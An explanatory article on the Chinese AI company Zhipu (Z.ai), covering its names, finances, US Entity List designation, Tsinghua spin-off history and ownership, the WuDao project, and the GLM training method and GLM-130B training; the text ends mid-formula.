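# Zhipu AI (Z.ai): its Tsinghua origins, state backing and place on the US Entity List

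## What Zhipu is and what its history turns on

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Three colleagues from the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University, founded it in June 2019, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence, saying that the company advances China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The company's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

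The company has changed its English name more than once, and documents from different years can look as if they concern different firms.

| Name | Period | Where a reader meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. | 2019 to 2025 | Chinese company records, the US Entity List |
| Zhipu AI | From the early years on | Brand name, press reports |
| Z.ai | Since July 2025 | Brand name outside China |
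| Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited | 2025 to 8 July 2026 | Hong Kong filings around the listing |
| Z.AI Co., Ltd. | Since 8 July 2026 | Hong Kong filings |

The name "Knowledge Atlas" is older than the table suggests. The Entity List entry in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of rules, already gives "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd." as an alias, next to "Zhipu AI". The company was using "Knowledge Atlas Technology" by December 2025, when it published its pre-listing documents in Hong Kong. *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026) dates the latest change to 8 July 2026, with a new English ticker name from 17 July. The Chinese name and the stock code, 2513, did not change.

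### What it makes and how it earns money

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. These pieces are called tokens, and providers usually bill by the token. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Zhipu's models are called GLM, short for General Language Model, which was originally the name of a training method.

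Zhipu has released many GLM models with open weights, which means it publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the models without paying Zhipu. Zhipu has no reliable way of knowing who runs these copies or for what.

Zhipu earns its money from two other arrangements. In on-premises deployment, it installs a model on the customer's own machines or private cloud. With an API, the customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers, and the customer pays by use. The difference matters when investigating who uses the models, because API requests pass through the provider's systems, while an installed model can run without the seller being able to observe its use.

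Until recently, Zhipu earned most of its revenue from installations. The figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 312.4 | 724.3 | 953.9 |
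| Share from on-premises deployment | 84.5% | 73.7% | 13.5% |
| Share from the API platform | 15.5% | 26.3% | 86.5% |
| Research and development (million yuan) | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Loss (million yuan) | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,072 |

Most of the reversal comes from API revenue, which grew from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million a year later. On-premises revenue fell from about 162 million yuan to about 129 million, and the company says it scaled back that business on purpose. Zhipu explains the shift by saying that early models could not finish a task alone, so customers bought a tool and had it fitted into their own systems. Customers also preferred this arrangement because they worried about data security and control. Once the models could write working software, developers began paying for a continuous service, and programming is now the main source of revenue. Zhipu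 is still not profitable. In the first half of 2026, it spent more than twice its revenue on research and development.

### Where it stands in late 2026

Zhipu competes with large Chinese internet companies, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and with younger specialists, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Several of them are cutting prices, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. MiniMax is the easiest to compare with Zhipu because it also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and publishes accounts. It took in $116.6 million in the first half of the year, according to Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, against about $142 million for Zhipu. Both companies earn a fraction of what the big US laboratories do.

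Zhipu's best result for model quality came in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*. Caixin Global places it second on the Code Arena ranking for front-end web development, which is only one type of task, behind Claude Fable 5 from the US company Anthropic. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August. GLM-5.4 followed for subscribers on 23 November, but without published benchmark results or a parameter count, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), so its rank was not yet known.

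Popularity changes just as fast. Before officially releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, Zhipu put the model online anonymously as Ox-Alpha. Within a week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that give developers access to models from many companies, and it had processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. By the end of November, other models were ahead. A headline that ran beside *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, put a single DeepSeek model at a record 100 trillion tokens a week and Tencent's Hunyuan in the top two. The two counts may not cover the same platforms, so the comparison is rough. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said in September that any lead on a single leaderboard is likely to vanish soon, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

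The share price is an even worse guide to Zhipu's rank among Chinese developers. Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 in January and raised HK$4.35 billion, a sum given by Wu and Singh in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. On 22 June the company was worth HK$1 trillion, or roughly HK$2,240 a share. On 1 September a share cost HK$1,230. On the morning of 4 December the price rose 20% and MiniMax's rose 48%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Zhipu clearly belongs to the leading group of Chinese developers, but the evidence here doesn't support a fixed rank within it.

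### A dated outline

Caixin Global is the source for the first three dates.

- 2006: Tang Jie of KEG begins work on AMiner, a search platform for academic research.
- June 2019: Tang, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing found Zhipu.
- August 2022: Zhipu unveils GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters.
- 21 May 2024: Zhipu signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on severe AI risks, at the Seoul summit, as Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* recounts.
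- 16 January 2025: the US rule placing Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List takes effect.
- July 2025: Zhipu releases GLM-4.5 with open weights and adopts the brand Z.ai abroad.
- 8 January 2026: Zhipu's H shares, meaning shares of a mainland company that trade in Hong Kong, make their debut.
- 22 June 2026: Zhipu's market value reaches HK$1 trillion.
- 8 July 2026: the company's English name becomes Z.AI Co., Ltd.
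- September 2026: Zhipu completes a financing of about US$5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: GLM-5.4 becomes available to subscribers.
- 4 December 2026: in its monthly return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), Zhipu reports 487.6 million shares, 46% of them unlisted.

### The dispute

The US Commerce Department made the government's public case in one sentence in the Federal Register, writing that Zhipu and the nine related companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The department did not name a contract, customer or project in the notice. Anyone who wants to supply Zhipu with goods, software or technology covered by the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now needs an export licence, which is a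 government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. The department's stated policy for these licence applications is a presumption of denial.

Zhipu's response is dated 15 January 2025, a day before the rule took effect. Cash (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, that the company "strongly opposes" the listing. In the full statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced in Chinese and English, Zhipu wrote that the decision "lacks factual basis", then described its origins at Tsinghua and listed its models. Zhipu did not mention military work, and the US had given no particulars of its accusation.

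A historian therefore has to work from Zhipu's wider dealings with the Chinese state, where it is easy to mistake government ties for military ones. A state-linked investor is a fund or company that a central, provincial, city or district government in China controls. Its stake in Zhipu gives that government a financial interest in the company and perhaps some influence over it, but is not evidence that an army unit uses GLM. The investor may also have wanted local jobs or a good return. A sale to a government office is a closer tie, but a model that answers citizens' questions about permits has no obvious military use. A military laboratory could also download a GLM model with open weights without Zhipu's knowledge. Armies do not publish all their contracts, so finding no military contracts in public records would not prove Zhipu right.

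Zhipu wrote that its Entity List designation would not materially affect its business because it controlled its core technology from end to end. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times that of a year earlier, which fits the prediction, though Zhipu might have grown faster or at lower cost with free access to American chips. By August 2026 it was running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Its *Interim Results Announcement* presents this as a way to control costs during a worldwide shortage of computing power. The switch alone doesn't show whether that was the motive, because a company that could no longer buy American processors would have had every reason to do the same.

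### What kinds of evidence there are

Filings with the Hong Kong exchange are the most reliable source on money and ownership, since a listed company has legal duties over what it publishes there. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026) names the holders who had to abstain from one of the votes at the shareholder meeting of 22 June 2026. Tang Jie personally held 26.8 million shares, about 6% of the company. A partnership whose name ties it to China's social security fund and to Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, held 6.7 million, or 1.5%. These counts establish who held how much on a given day, but not why the partnership bought its shares or whether anyone there ever influenced a decision at Zhipu. The filings also mix audited accounts with unaudited half-year figures and a good deal of promotion, and they contain little about the years before the company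 prepared to list.

Chinese company registries help with those earlier years and with tracing the group's structure through its subsidiaries. 新浪网's *智谱AI于浙江成立智谱新篇科技公司* (2026) relays a typical entry, for a new company in Zhejiang province that Zhipu wholly owns, with registered capital of 450 million yuan and Liu Debing as legal representative. Registered capital is the sum an owner undertakes to pay in, which may differ from what the owner has spent, and an entry like this doesn't show whether Zhejiang officials offered Zhipu anything to set up there.

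US rules are authoritative on which companies and items they cover and from what date, but they are much weaker evidence about the companies themselves. By regulation, an Entity List decision must rest on "specific and articulable facts", and a committee drawn from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, votes on each addition. In Zhipu's case, the committee published its conclusion but none of the facts behind it. Readers can be sure that a majority of the committee found the case sufficient, but they can't check that judgment.

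Research papers are good evidence for how Zhipu built its models, how large they were and who worked on them. Author lists and acknowledgements may also name a partner institution or a public grant. But joint work on a paper doesn't mean that a product was delivered, and Tsinghua academics publish plenty of work that Zhipu never sells.

Press reports cover what nobody is obliged to disclose, such as arguments inside the company or the mood of investors, but they also contain errors. The Standard and Stockopedia both reported that Zhipu's research spending rose 36.6% in the first half of 2026, while the company's own figures show a rise of 33.6%. Yicai Global's otherwise careful account of the same results called Zhipu's "Model-as-a-Service" platform "Mobility-as-a-Service".

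## The Tsinghua laboratory and the founding of the company, to 2019

KEG is part of Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology. The group specialised in knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things so that a program can follow them. For most of its history, its work had little to do with chatbots.

Suppose a database holds three facts: Chen wrote paper A, Chen works at Tsinghua, and paper B cites paper A. In a knowledge graph, Chen, Tsinghua and the two papers are points, and "wrote", "works at" and "cites" are the lines between them. To find which universities' work paper B drew on, a program starts at paper B, follows "cites" to paper A, follows "wrote" backwards to Chen, and then follows "works at" to Tsinghua. A keyword search could easily miss this connection, because there may be no document that mentions both paper B and Tsinghua.

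Building the graph is much harder than following the links. If a second Chen, a surgeon in Wuhan, publishes under the same name, the software has to separate their papers, perhaps by comparing co-authors and subjects. If it merges the two by mistake, the graph will list the surgeon as an expert on databases.

Zhipu began with knowledge graphs, an older technology than large language models. Its name still reflects this, since the second character of 智谱 is also the last character of 知识图谱, the Chinese for "knowledge graph". An editor can find a wrong line in a knowledge graph and delete it, but a large language model spreads what it has learned over billions of parameters, so there is no single entry to correct. By the company's account, knowledge-graph products were bringing in steady revenue by 2021, when its researchers had already started to train language models.

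### AMiner

KEG's best-known product was AMiner, the academic search platform that Tang Jie started in 2006, the year he completed his doctorate. It links each paper to its authors, the papers it cites and the conference where it appeared. Caixin Global puts AMiner's cumulative users since 2006 at more than 30 million.

Other computer scientists also used AMiner's data in their research. One of its public datasets covers about 2.1 million papers, 1.7 million authors, 8 million citations and 4.3 million co-authorships, according to *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025), a survey of software that suggests papers to researchers. About one in nine of the studies in the survey used an AMiner dataset. All of those researchers had to process the data further, and some added data from other sources. This is good evidence that AMiner mattered in research on paper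 recommendation, though the survey doesn't measure its use in other areas of computer science.

The Chinese state paid for at least part of AMiner indirectly, because Tsinghua is a public university and its staff worked on the platform for years. It is unclear how much more money came from research grants or companies. Zhipu founders Liu Debing and Li Juanzi, who were both involved in AMiner, both received a first prize for scientific progress from Beijing's city government in 2017 and a second prize from the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2021. The matching dates suggest that they won for the same projects. Such prizes are ordinary recognition for a successful Chinese laboratory.

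### The founders

Accounts differ on how many founders Zhipu had. Caixin Global names Tang, Zhang Peng and Liu. The company counts six, adding Li, Xu Bin and Wang Shaolan. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) credits two Tsinghua professors, Tang and Li. TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) describes the founders only as "Tsinghua alumni", which isn't quite right because Liu took his degrees elsewhere.

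These accounts differ mostly in how they define a founder. The three people Caixin names run the company, with Tang responsible for technology, Zhang for turning it into products and Liu for raising capital. Caproasia lists the professors. The company's longer list fits the ownership records best, since five of the six people on it were direct shareholders from the first day and the sixth, Wang, has a small interest through a partnership.

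Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist and remains at Tsinghua. According to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology news service, he directs the Foundation Model Research Center at the university's AI institute. He was not on Zhipu's board when the company listed.

Li is the group's senior academic. She received her doctorate from Tsinghua in 2000, joined the teaching staff in 2001 and has been a professor since 2008. In January 2019, five months before the company was founded, she became head of a centre for knowledge intelligence at the AI institute. She is a non-executive director of Zhipu, so she advises and votes on the board but doesn't manage the company.

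Zhang, the chief executive, joined KEG in 2005 after his master's degree and remained on Tsinghua's staff until December 2020, a year and a half after the founding. He also received a doctorate from Tsinghua in June 2025, while running the company.

Liu, now Zhipu's chairman, has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He spent five years at the Beijing research arm of Technicolor, a film and television technology company, before joining Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. Xu and Wang both have the title of co-founder, and neither was on the board at the listing. It is less clear what posts they held at Tsinghua or whether they kept them.

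So at least two of the six, Tang and Li, have worked for the university and the company at the same time for years. This is not unusual in China, and Tsinghua has rules for it.

### How a laboratory becomes a company

A Chinese professor can't simply take an invention to a start-up if it came out of university duties, project money or equipment. It counts as a "job-related" result, and neither the professor nor the research group has an automatic right to dispose of it. *从产业落地到出海* (李, 黄 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, advises companies to find out whether the professor, the group, the university or a university-owned business holds the rights. Beyond a general cooperation agreement, it says, a company needs a contract for the technology itself, proof that the university approved it, records of the handover and terms for later improvements. Otherwise, the company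 may be unable to develop the technology further without asking the university.

Tsinghua's technology transfer office set out the university's standard procedure for the next steps in a 2022 slide deck, *清华大学技术转移实践与探索*. Zhipu was founded in 2019, so the rules at the time may have differed in detail.

The university first registers the invention, judges its technical and commercial value, and decides whether to patent it. It can then keep ownership and license the technology to a company for a fee, sell it outright, or exchange it for equity. In an equity deal, which takes longest, an appraiser values the patents or software, and the company issues shares of that value instead of paying cash.

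| Deal | Value | Who decides | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Up to 1 million yuan | Technology transfer institute | 22 days |
| Licence or sale | Under 8 million yuan | Leading group on intellectual property | 45 days |
| Licence or sale | 8 million yuan or more | Standing committee of the university's Party committee | 52 days |
| Exchange for equity | Under 8 million yuan | Leading group and the committee for commercial assets | 75 days |
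| Exchange for equity | 8 million yuan or more | Standing committee of the university's Party committee | 84 days |

The times include fifteen days when the university publishes the plan so that people can object. The Communist Party's committee at Tsinghua makes the final decision on larger deals. This is a real link between a spin-off and the Party, but it applies to every company that takes valuable technology out of Tsinghua, including makers of vaccines and fuel cells.

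Once the university has shares, its asset management company looks after them. The university keeps 15% of the income from a deal, and the other 85% goes to the department's side, with at least 50% for the research team. The inventors can therefore make money even if they never join the company.

Tsinghua also bars its teachers, in principle, from being a company's legal representative or senior manager, unless the university lets them leave their posts to start a business. With permission, they can serve as chief scientist, adviser, director or supervisor, as Tang and Li do. When the university takes shares in a company in exchange for its technology, neither it nor its teachers should be the controlling or largest single shareholder, and professional managers should run the company.

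Infinigence, a Shanghai company that makes AI models run faster on different kinds of chip, is an example of what Tsinghua University (2026) calls "licence first, shares later". A team led by Wang Yu, who heads the electronic engineering department, developed the technology, and a group made up mainly of Tsinghua alumni registered the company in May 2023. That December, the university licensed some of its patents to Infinigence for 3 million yuan. By March 2025 the company had raised nearly 1 billion yuan, and Tsinghua exchanged the technology for new shares at a value of 99.9 million yuan. Licensing first let the company start work before anyone had to agree on what the technology was worth.

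Zhipu is one of many such companies. Tsinghua University counts 218 spin-offs from 2015 to 2020 and another 62 in 2021 alone.

### What happened in June 2019

On 11 June 2019, eight shareholders set up Zhipu as a limited liability company with registered capital of 10 million yuan.

| Shareholder | Stake at the founding |
|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu Debing controls | 49.38% |
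| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture capital fund | 10.67% |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% |
| Liu Debing | 0.80% |
| Xu Bin | 0.80% |
| Zhang Peng | 0.40% |

Tsinghua University doesn't appear in the table, but the 12% held by Huakong Technology Transfer is the best candidate for a Tsinghua stake in Zhipu. The university lists Huakong, alongside its own research office, as a service organisation for the Infinigence deal, so Huakong worked within Tsinghua's system for moving technology into companies. It's not certain that the university held the shares through Huakong. Zhipu classes Huakong as an independent third party, but that stock-exchange category concerns connections to Zhipu and its insiders, so a company owned by Tsinghua could still qualify.

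If the shares did belong to Tsinghua, a public university was an investor in Zhipu from its founding, well before the city governments invested. Huakong's part of the registered capital comes to only about 1.2 million yuan, and it is unclear whether Huakong contributed cash or technology.

It is also unclear whether Huakong still has the shares. If it neither bought nor sold any, the new shares Zhipu issued to later investors would have reduced its original 12% stake to only about 3% just before the listing and about 2.5% by November 2026. Two funds with similar names, Beijing Huakong and Qingdao Huakong, invested later and together held another 2% before the listing. A man named Zhang Yang ultimately controls the firms that manage them, so their stakes shouldn't be counted as Tsinghua's.

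The division of shares also fits Tsinghua's rule against teachers as controlling owners, at least on paper. Liu held just over half of the company, through Lianpai and in his own name, and the two professors together held 26%. It is unclear whether Liu counted as university staff then, or whether the rule already existed in this form. The arrangement fits the rule less well now. DigiTimes describes Tang and Liu as Zhipu's effective controllers, holding 37% of the votes with their allies in April 2025. Tang was still directing a centre at Tsinghua.

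In April 2021, in a second transaction that looks like a university deal, a Beijing company called Chuangxin Zhiyuan (创新智源) agreed to contribute intellectual property to Zhipu in exchange for shares. The property was appraised at about 20.4 million yuan, and Chuangxin Zhiyuan received 5% of the company. As in the Infinigence case, the company came first and the technology followed once there was something to value. If the property came from Tsinghua, and if the university already applied its later thresholds, the Party's standing committee would have had to approve the exchange. But the contributor was neither the university nor Huakong, and it would be wrong to count this as a Tsinghua stake without knowing who owned Chuangxin Zhiyuan and who had made the inventions.

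The terms on which Zhipu could use KEG's earlier work are the least documented part of its founding. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) says the company was founded "based on the research achievements" of KEG. A Reuters story, republished by Fidelity as *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*, calls it a spinoff from a Tsinghua laboratory. Both descriptions are fair, but neither mentions a specific patent, piece of software or licence fee. Some of what moved to the company in 2019 was surely the founders' own knowledge, which they could use without a contract.

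### Is Zhipu "a Tsinghua company"?

Tsinghua does not own a controlling stake in Zhipu. Even if Huakong acted for the university and kept every share, the university's stake would have been 12% at the founding and about 3% before the listing. Tang and Li teach at Tsinghua, but they hold their shares as individuals.

Zhipu's personnel are strong evidence of its ties to Tsinghua. Six of the nine directors at the time of the listing had studied or worked at the university. They include two serving professors, Li and Xie Deren, an independent director from the school of economics and management. Zhang Xiaohan, the staff representative on the board, joined Zhipu in October 2021 while she was still a master's student at Tsinghua. The company names Tsinghua among the places where its core research staff gained their experience, and it says it uses joint research with universities to spot and hire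 young scientists. These ties mean that the company and the university know a great deal about each other, though not that the board takes orders from Tsinghua.

In September 2023 Zhipu bought Lingxin, another company from the same department. Huang Minlie, then an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua, had founded it two years earlier. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that Zhipu had already invested in Lingxin in 2021 and 2023, and quoted an industry insider who valued it at hundreds of millions of yuan. That valuation looks too high, because Zhipu later disclosed that it paid about 73 million yuan for the 95% it didn't already own, which values the whole company at roughly 77 million.

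Zhipu and KEG work so closely on research that it can be hard to separate their contributions. Zhipu describes the partnership as lasting and systematic, and says it helps keep the company's technical direction consistent. By mid-2025 Zhipu claimed about 500 influential papers with more than 58,000 citations. The count includes work by its academic advisers as well as its own research team, so it is a poor measure of what its employees achieved alone. In March 2024 the China Institute of Electronics awarded a prize to Liu, Zhang and Li, apparently for shared work. By then, two of them were running the company and the third was a professor.

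GLM did not exist when Zhipu was founded in June 2019, and the company dates the start of its development to 2020. Any rights Zhipu obtained at its founding could have covered at most KEG's older technology, such as knowledge graphs and academic search. Tang and Li held university posts during the early GLM work, as did Zhang until December 2020. Under the principle that 李 and colleagues describe, the university could have a claim to anything the three invented with its money or equipment. Ownership of the first GLM inventions would therefore depend on what Zhipu and Tsinghua agreed from 2020 onwards.

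## From WuDao to GLM-130B, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It could attempt a new task after reading a few examples, whereas earlier models usually needed extra training for each one. Caixin Global treats the launch as the first turning point in Zhipu's history, because the company then committed to large models. In a podcast interview transcribed as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang Jie dates the idea of training a model on all the world's data to 2018, and the start of the work to the autumn of 2020.

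Tang thought knowledge graphs were still useful alongside language models. He complained in the interview that most of what GPT-3 produced was incorrect, and hoped to make such output more accurate by combining models with stored knowledge. In 2013 his group had built XLORE, a knowledge graph that links Chinese and English encyclopedia entries. XLORE helped to train the new model, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, but it is unclear how much difference it made.

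### WuDao and the Beijing institute

The new project, WuDao, belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), not to Zhipu. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government established BAAI in November 2018, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). The Beijing Municipal Government credits the city's science commission and Haidian, the district where Tsinghua is located, with establishing it. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) also lists the city's Communist Party committee among its sponsors. BAAI is formally a non-profit, and scholars and technology companies take part in it, but it is backed by the government. The United States later added BAAI to the Entity List too.

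The only figure for the government's spending, 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019, comes from a technology blog, TechRecipe's *Will Chinese AI pre-learning models outperform Google and Open AI models?* This is weak evidence, and both years fall before WuDao began. According to Ding and Xiao, the Chinese state had traditionally paid for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. With BAAI and two similar laboratories in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, it moved to institutes that pool money, staff and computing power and often build the models themselves.

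Tang was BAAI's vice director for academic affairs and led the WuDao team of more than a hundred researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 he was at once a Tsinghua professor, a senior figure at this state-backed institute and a founding shareholder of Zhipu.

The podcast's host asked Tang how researchers could stay out of the rivalry between governments and militaries, given that much Chinese research funding comes from the state. Tang answered that he wanted to do science for the whole world, but that there was also "national research, which means we should do something on demand". He tied this to the national research plan and said it was probably the same everywhere. He was speaking about researchers in general, not about Zhipu, and did not mention any military work.

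Zhipu's own part in WuDao is less clear. Caixin Global reports that the company participated. Tsinghua University says Zhipu worked with BAAI and the chatbot company Xiaoice to develop Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" that ran on WuDao. The university also says Tang's team created Zhipu to develop uses for WuDao, but the company was more than a year old when the project started. More likely, the team gave the commercial work to a company it already had.

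BAAI and Zhipu may also have had a financial link. BAAI's Chinese name is Zhiyuan (智源), and Chuangxin Zhiyuan made a technology-for-shares deal with Zhipu a month after BAAI unveiled the first version of WuDao. The timing fits well, but the shared name doesn't prove that Chuangxin Zhiyuan belonged to BAAI. If it did, a state-backed institute became a Zhipu shareholder in 2021, probably by handing over technology from its own research.

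### What 1.75 trillion parameters meant

BAAI presented WuDao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. The South China Morning Post announced in the headline of Feng's article, *US-China tech war*, that Beijing-funded researchers had surpassed Google and OpenAI.

Ding and Xiao describe WuDao 2.0 as a series of models that included a language model, an image generator called CogView and a model for matching pictures with text. The figure of 1.75 trillion parameters refers to one very large mixture-of-experts model within the project.

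In a dense model such as GPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called a gate. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, explain the procedure in their account of the software that made WuDao's largest model possible. The gate gives each expert a score for the incoming token. The model runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

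y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the input, gᵢ(x) is the score of expert i, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. The other experts take up memory but don't run on this token, so developers can add many parameters with little extra computation.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues later disclosed in *GLM-130B* (2022) that WuDao's largest model had 480 experts, but they did not say how many of them process each token. He and colleagues used two per token in their speed tests. With that setting, even if the experts held nearly all of the model's 1.75 trillion parameters, only about 7 billion would be active at a time, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. The other parameters are still useful because different tokens use different experts. He and colleagues found that a model with 96 experts per layer did better than an ordinary model using the same amount of computation. But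 a mixture-of-experts model with ten times GPT-3's parameters isn't ten times as capable as GPT-3, and it may well be less capable.

Nobody outside the project could settle the matter. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Tang said his team had not compared WuDao with GPT-3 because it couldn't get access to OpenAI's API. He also said the team had trained a 100-trillion-parameter model in June 2021, though not to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. The team only wanted to prove that it could be done, so training a model of record size in those years could be more a test of the training system than of the model itself.

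The team trained WuDao's largest model on a Sunway supercomputer. Tang considered the model too expensive to host, so partner companies took copies away on hard disks. According to Caixin Global, the cost and long training times pushed Zhipu towards smaller models based on GLM, another idea from the WuDao project.

### The GLM training method

*GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) presents a single training method intended for both understanding and writing text. At the time, researchers tended to use Google's BERT model for tasks such as classifying a sentence, and OpenAI's GPT models for writing. GLM's method is called autoregressive blank infilling. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces text one token at a time, predicting each one from the tokens before it.

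Take the sentence "The old dog sleeps by the fire", and treat each word as one token.

The training software first removes random runs of consecutive words, called spans. Suppose it removes "old dog" and "fire". Each span leaves a single blank, however long it was, so the text becomes "The ___ sleeps by the ___". Spans average about three tokens, and the software keeps removing them until at least 15% of the text is gone. (The example removes more than that because the sentence is so short.)

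Next, the software shuffles the spans. Say that "fire" now comes before "old dog". The model then predicts the missing words in that order.

| Step | What the model has to work with | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ___ sleeps by the ___ | fire |
| 2 | The same text, plus "fire" | end of this blank |
| 3 | The same text, plus "fire" | old |
| 4 | The same text, plus "fire" and "old" | dog |
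| 5 | The same text, plus "fire" and "old dog" | end of this blank |

If c stands for the text with blanks, and the end markers are left out, the probability that the model fills in everything correctly is

p(fire | c) × p(old | c, fire) × p(dog | c, fire, old)

Training adjusts the parameters to maximize this product, on average, over many texts and random orders. Because the blanks are shuffled, the model can't rely on always filling the left-hand one first, so it has to learn how the missing pieces depend on one another.

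Each missing word also has two position numbers, one for the place of its blank in the sentence and one for its place within the blank. "Dog", for example, is the second word in a blank at position two. The model never receives the length of a blank, so it has to predict where to stop.

BERT would get the same sentence with three separate masks, one each for "old", "dog" and "fire". It can use the words on both sides of a mask, but it predicts each missing word independently, so its prediction for "dog" doesn't depend on its prediction for "old". The number of masks also reveals how many words are missing. GPT reads only from left to right, so when it predicts "dog" it can use "The old" but not "sleeps by the fire". GLM reads the remaining text in both directions, as BERT does, and generates the missing text in sequence, as GPT does.

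Du and colleagues trained GLM and BERT models of equal size on the same data and compared them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The larger GLM averaged 77.0 and the larger BERT 72.0. Part of GLM's lead came from posing the tasks as fill-in-the-blank questions, since BERT's average rose to 73.2 when it got such questions too. Without shuffling, GLM's average fell to 68.5.

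A GLM trained to fill in both short and long blanks predicted ordinary text worse than a GPT of the same size, and needed about a quarter more parameters to come close. The largest of these models had 515 million parameters, and GLM-130B had about 250 times as many.

### GLM-130B

GLM-130B came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and is now only of historical interest. It was the first large model to carry the GLM name, and its developers documented their work in unusual detail.

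The idea for GLM-130B came up at a KEG meeting in December 2021. The group wanted a dense model in Chinese and English that outsiders could download and run on one server. The need to run on one server determined its size. At two bytes each, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight 40-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chips.

The team trained GLM-130B on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. The English text came from the Pile, a public collection. Most of the Chinese text came from WuDaoCorpora, which BAAI had released, and the team collected the rest from online forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. Tasks with written instructions, such as summarising an article, made up 5% of the tokens.

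Training of GLM-130B ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 96 servers containing 768 A100 chips. (Ding and Xiao list "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs", but 96 is the number of servers.) Caixin Global reports that Zhipu saved money in this period by buying used graphics chips from game developers. Those chips probably didn't train GLM-130B, because Zeng and colleagues describe 60 days of access to a cluster, which sounds more like a rental or a loan. Earlier that spring, the team had got its training code to run on Chinese hardware, including Huawei's Ascend 910, Hygon's processors and Sunway machines, but it still used American chips for the actual training run.

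More than 30 attempts failed before that run. Training should steadily reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, but in models of this size the loss would suddenly jump, and sometimes it never came back down. Zeng and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the 16-bit numbers they used to save memory and time, which can't hold very large values.

They made three main repairs. A technique called DeepNorm kept values from growing too large in the deeper layers. For the step that decides how much weight each token gives to the others, they switched to 32-bit numbers. The last repair concerned the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. In early training its gradients, the signals that tell the software how to correct the parameters, were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and a spike in them tended to come a few steps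 before a collapse. The team replaced each embedding e with

0.1 × e + 0.9 × (a copy of e that passes back no gradient)

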